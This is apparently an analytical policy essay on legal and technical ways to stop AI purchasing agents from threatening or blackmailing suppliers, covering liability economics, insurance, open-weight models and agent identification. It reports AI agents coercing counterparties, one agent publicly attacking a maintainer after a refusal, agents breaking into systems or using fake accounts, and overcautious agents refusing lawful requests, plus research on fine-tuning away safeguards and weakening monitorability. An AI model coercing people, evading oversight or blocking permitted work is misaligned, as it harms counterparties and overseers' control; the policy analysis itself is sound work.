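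Searches of test records can miss rare incidents. Anthropic looked through roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases of Claude breaking into real computer systems, and disclosed three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, and the company found a fourth case only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

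An automated search for threats would also have to catch hints and euphemisms, and this may get harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't build it to gain capability.

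Threats are easier to find than secret sabotage because somebody receives them. A supplier could forward the message about the private email to a regulator, who could then ask the retailer which model wrote it and how many negotiations that model had conducted. The regulator would need the number of negotiations to turn complaints into a rate. That rate would probably be an underestimate, because suppliers who gave in to keep a secret are the least likely to complain.

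## Which approach prevents more coercion, and at what cost

Suppliers who keep quiet about threats weaken conduct law too, because a retailer that nobody sues has little financial reason to restrain its agent. Shavell (1983) considered the same weakness in accident law. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, he compared making people pay for harm they cause with regulating their behaviour beforehand. He argued that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

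### Shavell's four factors

Several parties each know part of the risk that an agent will threaten someone. The retailer knows what it owes its suppliers, the developer knows how it trained the model, and the supplier knows that it received a threat. The supplier's knowledge favours conduct law because, as Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, liability makes use of what victims know about how harm occurs. But neither the retailer nor the supplier is likely to know how often the model threatens people in general, which a regulator could measure once on everyone's behalf.

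In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them. The safer firms then take more care than they need to, and the more dangerous ones take too little. A single limit on threats would have the same effect if it applied both to an agent that orders stationery and to one that negotiates hospital bills with patients whose medical records it can read.

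A large retailer sued over a coerced discount can usually pay, since the discount is small compared with its assets. Ability to pay matters more for someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who may be a private individual with little money.

Conduct law's greatest weakness is the low chance that a victim will sue. A supplier that sues over a threat to reveal its secret risks losing a large customer and making the secret public, and a loss of $20,000 doesn't justify $30,000 in legal fees. Shavell points out that when suing would cost more than they lost, victims may not sue, even where the prospect of a lawsuit would have led someone to take a very cheap precaution.

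The cost of running each system is harder to compare. Courts examine a firm's conduct only after somebody complains, which Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, treats as a basic advantage of negligence law. A regulator has to test every model, including those that never threaten anyone. But when lawsuits do happen, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, according to estimates Shavell cites. A few developers also supply the models behind many agents, so one round of tests could cover millions of negotiations, as long as retailers' instructions don't change the results much.

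Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical civil wrong, while serious hazards to health and the environment need direct regulation. Coercion by AI agents falls between the two. A threatened supplier usually knows who is responsible, unlike most people who fall ill from polluted air, but it has stronger reasons not to sue.

### When a threat pays

Suppose a threat gains the retailer $5,000 in discounts and costs the supplier $20,000, because the lost income also makes the supplier default on a loan. If courts make the retailer pay for the whole loss, the threat is unprofitable only when the chance of paying is above 25%, since 25% of $20,000 is $5,000. More generally, liability deters the threat when

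*q* × min(*mh*, *y*) > *g*

Here *q* is the chance that the retailer has to pay, *h* is the supplier's loss, *m* is any multiplier the court applies to damages, *y* is the retailer's assets and *g* is its gain. The formula uses the smaller of the two amounts ("min") because the retailer can't pay more than it has.

The chance of paying damages could be well below 25%. If 40% of threatened suppliers consult a lawyer, half of those sue, and half of those who sue win, the chance is 10%. The table shows how the result changes with the other quantities.

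| Chance of paying | Damages | Defendant's assets | Expected payment | Does the threat still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $20,000 | Ample | $6,000 | No |
| 30% | $20,000 | $15,000 | $4,500 | Yes |
| 10% | $20,000 | Ample | $2,000 | Yes |
| 10% | $60,000 (tripled) | Ample | $6,000 | No |
| 10% | $60,000 (tripled) | $15,000 | $1,500 | Yes |
| 1% | $60,000 (tripled) | Ample | $600 | Yes |

Shavell's formula sets the multiplier at 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance that the defendant pays, so that the expected payment equals the harm. If that chance is 10%, damages are ten times the loss, although anything above 2.5 times would deter this threat. If it is 1%, just deterring the threat takes damages of more than 25 times the loss, and the defendant needs over $500,000 to pay them.

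American courts would resist multipliers that large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish or deter, should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would allow far larger awards where an agent's misconduct suggests that it could have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, that risk had an expected cost of $2 billion, so Weil would award each victim another $20 million. He concedes that courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike high multiples. His argument would also rarely apply to a threat over a 15% discount.

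Cancelling the agreement, the supplier's most promising remedy under existing law, deters even less. If the court only makes the retailer return the $5,000, a threat that costs nothing to send is still profitable as long as the retailer has any chance of keeping the money. Legal fees and bad publicity might make it unprofitable.

A retailer may still take too little care when its chance of paying damages is above 25%. Suppose its agent makes 100 such threats a year, a filter would stop them all, and the chance of paying damages for each is 30%. The filter would save the retailer $600,000 in expected damages but cost it $500,000 in lost discounts, so the retailer would pay at most $100,000 for it. If it acted only in its own interest, it would therefore reject a $200,000 filter, even though the filter is worth $1.5 million to the retailer and its suppliers together.

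A disposition mandate doesn't depend on anyone suing, but it may block lawful bargaining. Suppose that without a mandate, agents would make 1,000 of these threats in a million negotiations, and each threat would destroy $15,000 of value (the supplier's loss minus the retailer's gain). A mandate that prevented 900 of them would save $13.5 million. But suppose it also made agents so cautious that in 20,000 negotiations they didn't mention a cheaper rival. Often the supplier would just keep money that the retailer would otherwise have saved. But sometimes the retailer would keep buying from a less efficient producer, which would waste resources. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the mandate would do more good than harm if this waste averaged less than $675 across the 20,000 cases.

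If models already threaten people only a tenth as often, the break-even figure falls to $67.50. A mandate is therefore most valuable where developers have done the least voluntarily to prevent threats. If a retailer already has a 30% chance of having to pay, ordinary damages would deter it from ordering threats, and a mandate would mainly help with threats nobody planned.

### The case for conduct law

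The argument for relying on conduct law runs as follows:

1. The same message can be wrongful or lawful depending on facts such as whether a debt is due.
2. A court can establish those facts afterwards, but a tester has to make them up in advance.
3. A limit on threats will therefore miss some wrongful messages and discourage some lawful ones.
4. Firms that have to pay for the harm their agents do will look for cheap ways to prevent it, and they know more about these than a regulator does.
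5. The law should therefore make firms pay, and leave training to them.

The first three premises are convincing for message (b), about money the retailer owes, and message (c), about the faulty labels. They matter much less for message (d), because few facts would make it acceptable to demand a discount by threatening to publish a private email. In a later article on the economics of threats, Shavell gives an example of a common, legal threat, which is to withdraw business unless the price falls. The drawbacks of a mandate therefore depend largely on whether it discourages threats like that one or covers only threats to reveal secrets.

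Weil makes a strong argument for the fourth premise. Regulators can force companies to adopt established safety practices, but they have few ways to make companies look for better ones. Ordinary negligence law has the same limitation, since a firm that follows accepted practice isn't careless. Under strict liability, the firm pays for whatever harm remains, so it gains from each improvement. This would reward the kind of trial and error that led Anthropic to a better way to train out blackmail.

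But the premise holds only if firms actually pay. If the retailer in the example had a 10% chance of paying, it would do better to keep its threatening agent than to install a free filter. Strict liability would help by removing the need to prove carelessness, but the supplier would still have to come forward, and the law would have to allow claims for purely financial loss.

### The case for a mandate

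Supporters of a training mandate can start from the fact that less deters an agent than a person from making threats. A human buyer has to write the message, may feel ashamed of it, and risks prison, while an agent can send thousands as its principal sleeps. Lawfare's workshop proceedings note that agents which only do what their principals intend have no fear of imprisonment or reputational damage, and no innate morality. The passage is about government agents, but the same is true of a retailer's agent.

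The retailer can still fear punishment for the agent's conduct and constrain the agent accordingly, just as the owner of a delivery van can fit a speed limiter to avoid fines. But a firm that employs people faces a second deterrent, because an employee may refuse, resign or go to the police. Replacing the employee with an agent removes this deterrent, and training the agent to refuse would partly restore it.

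A large number of threats helps conduct law in one respect, although it also seems to favor a mandate because courts could never hear thousands of disputes over discounts. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 100 threats, each with only a 1% chance of leading to a successful claim. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If that claim gives the other 99 suppliers access to the agent's message log and they all recover their losses, the retailer's expected payment is about $1.3 million, well above its $500,000 gain. Without the log, the expected payment is only $20,000.

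A duty to keep message logs could deter more coercion than tripling the damages would. Human buyers who make threats by telephone leave no such record. The effect depends on courts letting other suppliers see the logs disclosed in one supplier's case, and it is weak against someone who sends a single threat. For a small operator with few assets and one target, preventing the threat has a much clearer advantage over punishing it.

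A mandate prevents only as much coercion as its tests detect, and a model that scores well on an official test may still coerce in real negotiations. Supporters can reply that even an imperfect mandate would remove the worst models. That is a good reason to have one if its drawbacks are small, but it doesn't justify discouraging large numbers of lawful threats to buy elsewhere.

### Whether insurers would make agents safer

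Firms often insure against liability, so the effect of liability on them depends on what insurers do. Weil wants developers of potentially dangerous models to buy insurance in amounts that rise with the models' capabilities. A developer could release a model only if an insurer or the developer's own investors agreed to cover the risk, so the release would need approval from someone more cautious than the developer.

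Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers probably wouldn't do that job well, based on the history of insurance against cyberattacks. Firms rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data on how often they happened. Insurers judged a customer's security from long questionnaires that missed technical details, then mostly set premiums by revenue or industry. A firm that improved its security often got no discount. Insurers did help customers limit their legal exposure, for example by bringing in lawyers early to keep information about an incident out of later lawsuits.

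Coerced discounts would be hard to insure for similar reasons. Few suppliers report them, and an insurer would learn almost nothing by asking a retailer in a questionnaire whether its agent makes threats. But bargaining is easier to simulate than a cyberattack, because an insurer can run the agent through thousands of negotiations before setting a premium. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes something similar at Munich Re, which has done its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures.

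That kind of cover is still unusual. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. CSIS thinks the insurers' withdrawal threatens the adoption of AI.

The withdrawal of insurance is less obviously bad for deterring threats. A large retailer without insurance pays the supplier from its own funds, so it has more reason to control its agent than if an insurer paid and kept the premium the same. The withdrawal does more damage where the operator is too poor to pay, because the supplier then has nobody to collect from. Weil's compulsory insurance would let victims collect even if it did little to improve the agents.

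### The objection to perfect enforcement

An agent that cannot break a rule enforces it completely, and people often resent complete enforcement even of rules they support. Lawfare's proceedings cite a speed camera in Zurich that the authorities scrapped after it had issued millions in fines. The proceedings warn that automated compliance could give force to rules that officials seldom apply and legislators never expected to be applied so strictly. They tentatively conclude that agents probably shouldn't follow every law perfectly.

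The objection is strongest against a general mandate to follow the law. For example, a tenant might ask an agent to tell the landlord that no rent will arrive until the heating works. In places where tenants must pay regardless, that is a threat to break a contract, and a law-following agent might refuse to send it, even though many landlords would have responded by repairing the heating. The tenant can still write the message personally, so enforcement isn't perfect, but people who rely on agents for their correspondence would lose a kind of informal pressure that the law tolerates in practice.

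Perfect enforcement is much harder to object to when the rule forbids blackmailing people with private secrets. Nobody benefits from a little blackmail the way a cold tenant benefits from paying rent late. A mandate could also be limited to unlawful threats that courts treat as serious, though its drafters would have to decide which threats qualify.

Judges work out the limits of hard bargaining by deciding disputes such as the one between Times Travel and its airline. If every agent stayed well within those limits, judges would see fewer such disputes and have fewer chances to correct a limit set in the wrong place.

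### What counterparties learn from a public mandate

In bargaining, the other side can learn from a public mandate what an agent will never do, an effect the mandate wouldn't have in car safety, for example. Whether that helps depends on what the agent gives up. The table shows gains and losses, in thousands of dollars, compared with an ordinary deal in which both sides behave well.

| Situation | Outcome | Retailer | Supplier |
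|---|---|---|---|
| Private email | The agent makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Private email | The supplier gives in to a threat | +15 | −15 |
| Private email | The supplier refuses and the agent publishes | −1 | −40 |
| Faulty goods | The supplier sends good stock | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty goods | The supplier sends faulty stock and the retailer pays | −20 | +10 |
| Faulty goods | The supplier sends faulty stock and the retailer withholds payment | −5 | −30 |

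With the private email, the supplier loses 15 by giving in and 40 if the agent publishes, so it should give in only if it thinks the chance of publication is above 37.5%. Once the supplier has refused, publishing costs the retailer 1 and gains it nothing. Shavell and Spier (2002) show in *Threats Without Binding Commitment* that a threat that is costly to carry out cannot extract money if the threatener isn't committed to it and can carry it out only once. The victim can refuse, knowing that the threatener would be better off not carrying it out.

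A human buyer might lose interest in a threat after a supplier refuses, but an operator can supply the missing commitment by configuring an agent always to follow through, much like the instruction in Rathbun's file not to stand down. If suppliers know this, the threat becomes credible and the retailer usually won't have to carry it out. A mandate that publicly ruled out publishing private information would remove that advantage. Suppliers could then negotiate with less fear of what the agent might find in their email, and firms would have less reason to build their own agents that always follow through.

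In the faulty goods case, by contrast, withholding payment costs the retailer 5 but paying for bad stock costs it 20, so the supplier has good reason to expect the retailer to withhold. This isn't extortion under the definition in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, because carrying out the threat must leave an extorter worse off.

Suppose, though, that a mandate makes agents pay every invoice, perhaps because testers couldn't tell disputed debts from genuine ones. The supplier then gains 10 whenever it sends faulty stock. If the agent withheld payment even 30% of the time, the supplier would lose 2 on average by cheating. The retailer can therefore protect itself without a ruthless agent, as long as suppliers can't be sure the agent will pay for whatever they send.

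The disadvantage grows if the supplier's negotiators are human, since the mandate wouldn't apply to them. A supplier could threaten to stop deliveries just before Christmas, knowing that the retailer's agent couldn't threaten to withhold payment in return. The agent could still find another supplier or pass the dispute to its principal, so a mandate should allow both.

Counterparties also have to believe the mandate works. But if suppliers assume that every approved agent is harmless, they may dismiss a real threat as a bluff, and the email then gets released, harming both sides. A supplier that receives such a threat should conclude that something is wrong with the agent's approval, and telling the regulator would be safer than testing whether the agent will carry out the threat.

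### Combining liability with a minimum standard

Shavell's 1983 model allows legislators to use both approaches. Each firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of harm, which falls as the firm spends more. The other symbols have the same meaning as before. If firms always pay in full, liability alone gives the best result. If they hardly ever pay, liability adds nothing to regulation. In the wide range between, using both is best. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would if it were acting alone, because the more dangerous firms will exceed it to avoid being sued.

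For purchasing agents, this favours a narrow mandate against threats like (d), with liability covering (b) and (c). A stricter mandate makes sense only where lawsuits are so rare that liability has almost no effect. However, Shavell assumes that firms weigh costs rationally and that more care always reduces harm. The second assumption may not hold when firms train agents to pass an official test.

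Courts could connect the two approaches by treating the use of a model without a non-coercive disposition as evidence of negligence. If the retailer used a model that had failed a public bargaining test, the supplier could cite the failure to show carelessness instead of paying an expert to examine the model. The supplier would still have to connect the failure to the message it received, because a model that failed for inventing false deadlines may have had no unusual tendency to reveal secrets.

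A safe harbour works in the opposite direction by protecting companies that meet a standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certification would protect developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue more generally that where innovation benefits society more than the firm, fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work, so meeting a safety standard should sometimes rule out liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

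Fully protecting developers whose bargaining agents pass the tests would be a mistake while those tests remain easy to train for. A protected developer would have little financial reason to investigate when suppliers began to complain. Reducing the penalty is safer, especially if the developer loses the reduction once it knows about threats and does nothing. The retailer should also remain liable when the developer is protected. Otherwise a manager who ordered the threat could point to the model's certificate, and the supplier would have nobody to sue.

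Disclosure is the least burdensome addition. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting duties to heavier liability because reports would give governments and insurers data they lack. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's safety reporting system, and licensed independent bodies to check companies' controls. The Institute for Law & AI argues that transparency would also make liability and private contracts work better. For purchasing agents, a useful report would include the number of negotiations the agent conducted and the number of threats the retailer's own filter blocked. Retailers might stop looking for threats if every discovery could lead to a lawsuit, so the reporting duty should also require them to monitor for threats.

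The most unusual option is to let counterparties cancel contracts that a non-compliant agent obtained. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest this for disadvantageous contracts, and it could enforce a mandate without many inspectors. Suppose a retailer's agent makes 1,000 contracts that save an average of $2,000 each by lawful bargaining, and one more that saves $5,000 through a threat. Under ordinary duress law, the retailer risks losing only the $5,000. If all the suppliers could cancel because the agent lacked the required disposition, the retailer would risk about $2 million, and its lawyers would probably insist on a compliant model before signing anything.

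California already has a similarly harsh rule for building work. A contractor without the required licence generally cannot sue for payment, and the customer can recover money already paid. This gives contractors a strong reason to get a licence, but it also lets some customers keep good work, such as a new kitchen, without paying for it.

Suppliers could abuse the wider rule in the same way. A supplier that nobody had threatened might cancel because market prices had risen since it signed. Legislators could prevent most of this abuse by limiting cancellation to contracts where the messages contain a threat and setting a deadline of perhaps six months. The retailer would then risk fewer contracts, but the supplier would no longer have to prove that it had no reasonable alternative.

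The supplier also needs a way to find out whether the agent complied. The law could require each contract to name the model and its certificate, and require the retailer to prove compliance if the supplier challenges it. The retailer would also have to produce any instructions it had added, because a certificate for the model alone wouldn't show whether the retailer had told it to be ruthless.

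## Enforcement when anyone can download and alter the model

A certificate describes the model that a regulator tested, but a retailer may be running a different one. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters, or weights. A retailer could fine-tune such a model on its own computers without the developer or the regulator finding out, and fine-tuning can weaken or remove a disposition not to make threats.

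Laws against coercive conduct apply regardless of the agent's dispositions, so a large retailer faces the same claims whichever model it uses. Enforcement is harder when the operator is difficult to sue. Someone who runs a private copy leaves no payment details or conversations with the developer, and may be anonymous, abroad, or too poor to pay damages.

A few altered models could undo much of what a mandate achieves. In the earlier example, a mandate cuts threats from 1,000 to 100 in every million negotiations. If operators then moved 0.5% of negotiations to altered models that made threats 5% of the time, the total would rise to about 350. If they moved 2%, it would rise to about 1,100, more than before the mandate. These figures probably overstate the damage, because some of those operators would already have been getting ordinary models to make threats by telling them to be ruthless.

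### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a progress index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

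An operator who wants a model that no regulator has approved gives up three or four months of progress. That delay hardly matters for blackmail, which the models in Anthropic's 2025 study could already carry out. It matters more for harder tasks, such as breaking into accounts to find a secret.

### Whether a trained disposition survives

Researchers have tried to give models dispositions that later training doesn't erase. How well this works depends heavily on whether the person altering the model wants to remove the disposition.

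One approach is to shape a model's dispositions from the start of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, adding documents about AI systems behaving well to one model's text, where they made up about 1% of the total. All the models then went through the same later training. The researchers asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in situations involving, for example, deception or a grab for power. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on the extra documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for an ordinary model.

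Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments about values into about 10% of the documents their models learned from. They later trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples unrelated to values. All the models then made worse moral choices, but those trained on the comments from the start still chose better than the rest. Refusals weakened more. On one set of harmful requests, compliance rose from about 2% before the chemistry training to between 20% and 60% after it. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data returned the rate to about 2%.

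That suggests a simple precaution for a retailer that wants to fine-tune a model on its product catalogue. The developer could publish safety examples with the weights, and the retailer could mix them into its training data. However, both studies used small models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how much this would help with a purchasing agent.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, got more worrying results in a setting closer to commerce. Their models chose crews for trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by hiring the cheapest crew. They trained a model on a large collection of documents about following the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When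 they repeated the fine-tuning with 2% of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

A retailer could cause something similar by accident. Suppose it fine-tunes an agent on its human buyers' old emails, and one in fifty contains a threat that worked. The retailer might never notice those emails, and questioning the agent might not reveal the problem. In the experiment, both versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally well in conversation, but the altered version's compliance fell more sharply as following the charter became more expensive. A tester would have to try the retailer's agent in negotiations where a threat would win a large discount.

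Anthropic's researchers had found that the benefits of similar documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but in one test by Baines and colleagues the benefits mostly disappeared. A model trained on the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a comparison model after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 8 points more often after a form of reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues caution that they worked from public descriptions of these methods, and that leading companies may do something different.

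All of this concerns people who alter a model for some other purpose. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone tries to remove a model's safeguards. They altered 21 open models in nine ways and scored each result from 0 to 1 by how fully the model then helped with harmful requests. They counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general ability. Every model could be made to score above 0.74. Special defences mostly failed, and one that helped a little had also cut the model's accuracy on the ability test from about 45% to 18%. Most of the models were small, but early tests on two larger ones gave similar results. The study measured obedience to harmful requests, not unprompted threats, but an operator who wants threats needs only a model that will make them when told to.

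The most durable defence researchers have found against retraining probably wouldn't stop someone from training a model to make threats. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from a model's training text. The model then resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, over ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand, because it had never learned the subject and good material to teach it is scarce. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Making threats is a general tendency, and someone retraining a model could explain blackmail to it without specialist knowledge.

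### Duties on developers and modifiers

The developer of an open model is usually easy to find and is the only party a regulator can reach before copies spread. A company that learns its closed model is threatening suppliers can change it or switch it off the same day. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can recall every copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, but operators who want the model to make threats won't install it. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model, even though others can more easily alter the model afterwards.

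A mandate could require the developer to test an open model as released and again after the kinds of fine-tuning that businesses commonly do. That would give developers a reason to train dispositions that such fine-tuning doesn't accidentally remove. Legislators should be much more careful about requiring a disposition to survive deliberate attempts to remove it. If Hossain and colleagues' results hold for larger models, no developer could meet that requirement, so it would effectively ban open release.

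The EU's AI Act requires much less. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. The provision reproduced by Interoperable Europe exempts developers from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that developers lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use, or if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

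The exemption makes little difference to the supplier because the two duties concern paperwork and do not restrict threats. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation also applies to open-source systems, but it may not cover overt threats.

The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. According to its *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The duties then cover only the modification. Freshfields, a law firm, says modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure should use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ computing operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

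Such a high threshold makes sense for capabilities, since making a model much more capable by further training usually takes a lot of computing. Changing its dispositions takes far less. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, so a modifier would have to train one on roughly 180 billion more to reach the threshold, about 600 times as many as in the longest retraining they used to attack their own defence. A retailer could remove all of a model's restraint and remain far below the Commission's threshold.

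A disposition mandate would work better if it depended on what the modified model is for. A business that fine-tunes a model and then lets it negotiate with outsiders could have to repeat the official bargaining test, however little computing the fine-tuning used. A student who alters a model for an experiment would be exempt. Firms with something to lose would probably comply, and a supplier could use a missing test result as evidence of carelessness. Someone who removed the disposition on purpose would ignore the rule, but prosecutors could at least prove that offence without showing that anyone intended a particular threat.

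The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*) also exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, which covers a hobbyist who uploads an altered model. A company that builds the hobbyist's model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, including the model. A business that substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer.

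Moonshot is harder to classify because it gives away a model's weights and also sells access to the same model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how demand for Kimi K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days in July 2026, and why free weights could still help it by letting other companies run the model. A court could reasonably see the free release as commercial activity. The developer would then argue that the model was safe when it was released. The supplier would gain little even by defeating this argument, since the Directive does not cover a coerced discount.

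### Duties on hosts, platforms and operators

Moonshot's shortage of capacity also shows why hosting companies matter. The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so operators usually have to rent it. Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. Drexel law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

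How much a host can fairly be asked to do depends on what it sells. Some hosts offer ready-made models and could test each one and remove those that fail. Others rent out bare machines and don't know what their customers run on them. To find an altered model, they would have to search customers' private files, which many businesses would reasonably refuse to allow. It would be better to require these hosts to check customers' identities, keep payment records, and cut off an agent after a credible complaint. None of these measures would affect an operator who runs a smaller model on a home computer.

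The platform where an agent acts can see what the agent does, though it can't see the model either. A site such as GitHub could require operators to register their agents and could preserve an account's records once someone complains. In the EU, a platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. In the United States, federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Congress would probably have to create any new duty. The purchasing agent would most likely send its threats by private email, which no platform oversees in this way.

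The operator is the natural defendant because it chose the model and wrote the instructions. If the operator is a large retailer, open weights mainly affect the evidence, since a retailer running a private copy may hold the only log of the agent's conversations and can delete it. A duty to keep logs therefore matters most for agents that run on private copies, and courts could presume that a missing log would have counted against the retailer.

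### Agent identifiers and certified hardware

Another approach is to make it hard for untraceable agents to operate. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. AI agents from several companies, working together to improve a home internet connection, gain unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, the cheap open-source agents that explored the network no longer exist. Another agent identified itself as a version of Claude, but nobody claims responsibility for it.

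A name that an agent gives itself proves very little, so Arbel and colleagues propose digital certificates. Each would belong to an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. An agent would need the certificate to make a contract for the corporation, and without it the law would not treat the agent's act as the corporation's. They doubt that enough people would adopt the system voluntarily.

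This would mean that an unidentified agent couldn't bind the supplier to a 15% discount, and that the supplier would know whom to sue if an identified agent threatened it. But an agent needs a certificate only for acts that depend on legal authority, so it can still publish a private email without one.

The same limit applies if suppliers refuse to deal with unverified agents. A retailer needs suppliers' agreement to buy anything, so if most suppliers insisted on verification, it would have a commercial reason to comply even without a mandate. But refusal gives much less protection against an agent that can retaliate in public, as MJ Rathbun did when it attacked Scott Shambaugh after a refusal of that kind.

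Verification could also include a deposit, so that victims could collect something even if the operator has few assets. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging agents $100 in bitcoin for each submission. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from somebody.

A certificate that names the owner doesn't reveal whether the owner has altered the model. Certified hardware could help with that. Some processors can already produce a signed report of the software they have loaded, and a check on an AI agent might work like this:

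1. The regulator publishes a fingerprint of each approved model. This is a short code calculated from the weights, and in practice it changes if anyone alters even one of them.
2. The processor calculates the fingerprint of the model it loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip.
3. The supplier's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published list.

An altered model would fail the third step, but so would a harmless version that a retailer had fine-tuned on its catalogue, unless the regulator approved that version separately. The report would also need to cover the retailer's instructions. The system protects only people who check. An operator could also negotiate through an approved agent and use a different model to send the threat from an ordinary email account.

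Governments could go further and require every AI chip to refuse unapproved models. This would take years to become effective, because older chips would stay in use, and it would give whoever controlled the list of approved models power over what everyone else could run. That is far too much power to create just to prevent coerced discounts, though some people might accept it to prevent much larger dangers.

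### What would have caught Rathbun's operator

Rathbun's operator used ordinary models from several providers and gives no sign of having altered their weights. The table compares that setup with a harder case, in which the operator runs the same agent at home on a private, altered copy of a model.

| Measure | The actual setup | A private, altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining or conduct test before release | Might have made the attack less likely, if testers had used combative instructions | Little effect, because the operator could remove the disposition |
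| Monitoring by model providers | The provider whose model wrote the post might have noticed, but each saw only part of the activity | No provider to do the monitoring |
| Duty on people who modify models | Wouldn't apply to a change in the instruction file | Would apply, once somebody identified the operator |
| Identity checks by model providers and hosts | Could have led a court to the operator | No help, because the operator rents nothing |
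| Registration of agents on GitHub | Could have led a court to the operator | The same |
| Certified hardware | Could have shown which model wrote the post | Could have kept the agent off GitHub, if GitHub required approved models |

GitHub is the only company that appears in both versions. Shambaugh reports that the agent's code, comments and blog posts all went through GitHub's command-line tool. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. A legal duty to preserve such records would spare victims from relying on a company's goodwill.

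An agent can evade registration by posing as a human, much as Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts in the UK government test. To prevent this, GitHub would have to verify its human users too, and many of them have good reasons to stay anonymous. As a compromise, people could keep their pseudonyms in public while a separate body held their names and released them only under a court order. Dissidents might still not trust that body, and an agent with a stolen identity would still pass verification.

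Most of the measures in the table would have helped Shambaugh only after the attack. But if the operator had known that a court could find them, they might have read the agent's posts, and they would have had eight hours to notice that something was going wrong.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release can point to benefits unrelated to avoiding the law. O'Brien and colleagues mention transparency, research and a wider distribution of power. The studies of durable dispositions relied on models whose weights the researchers could alter. Open models are also cheap. A report by Mozilla, which makes open-source software, found Chinese open models drastically cheaper to use than the leading American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

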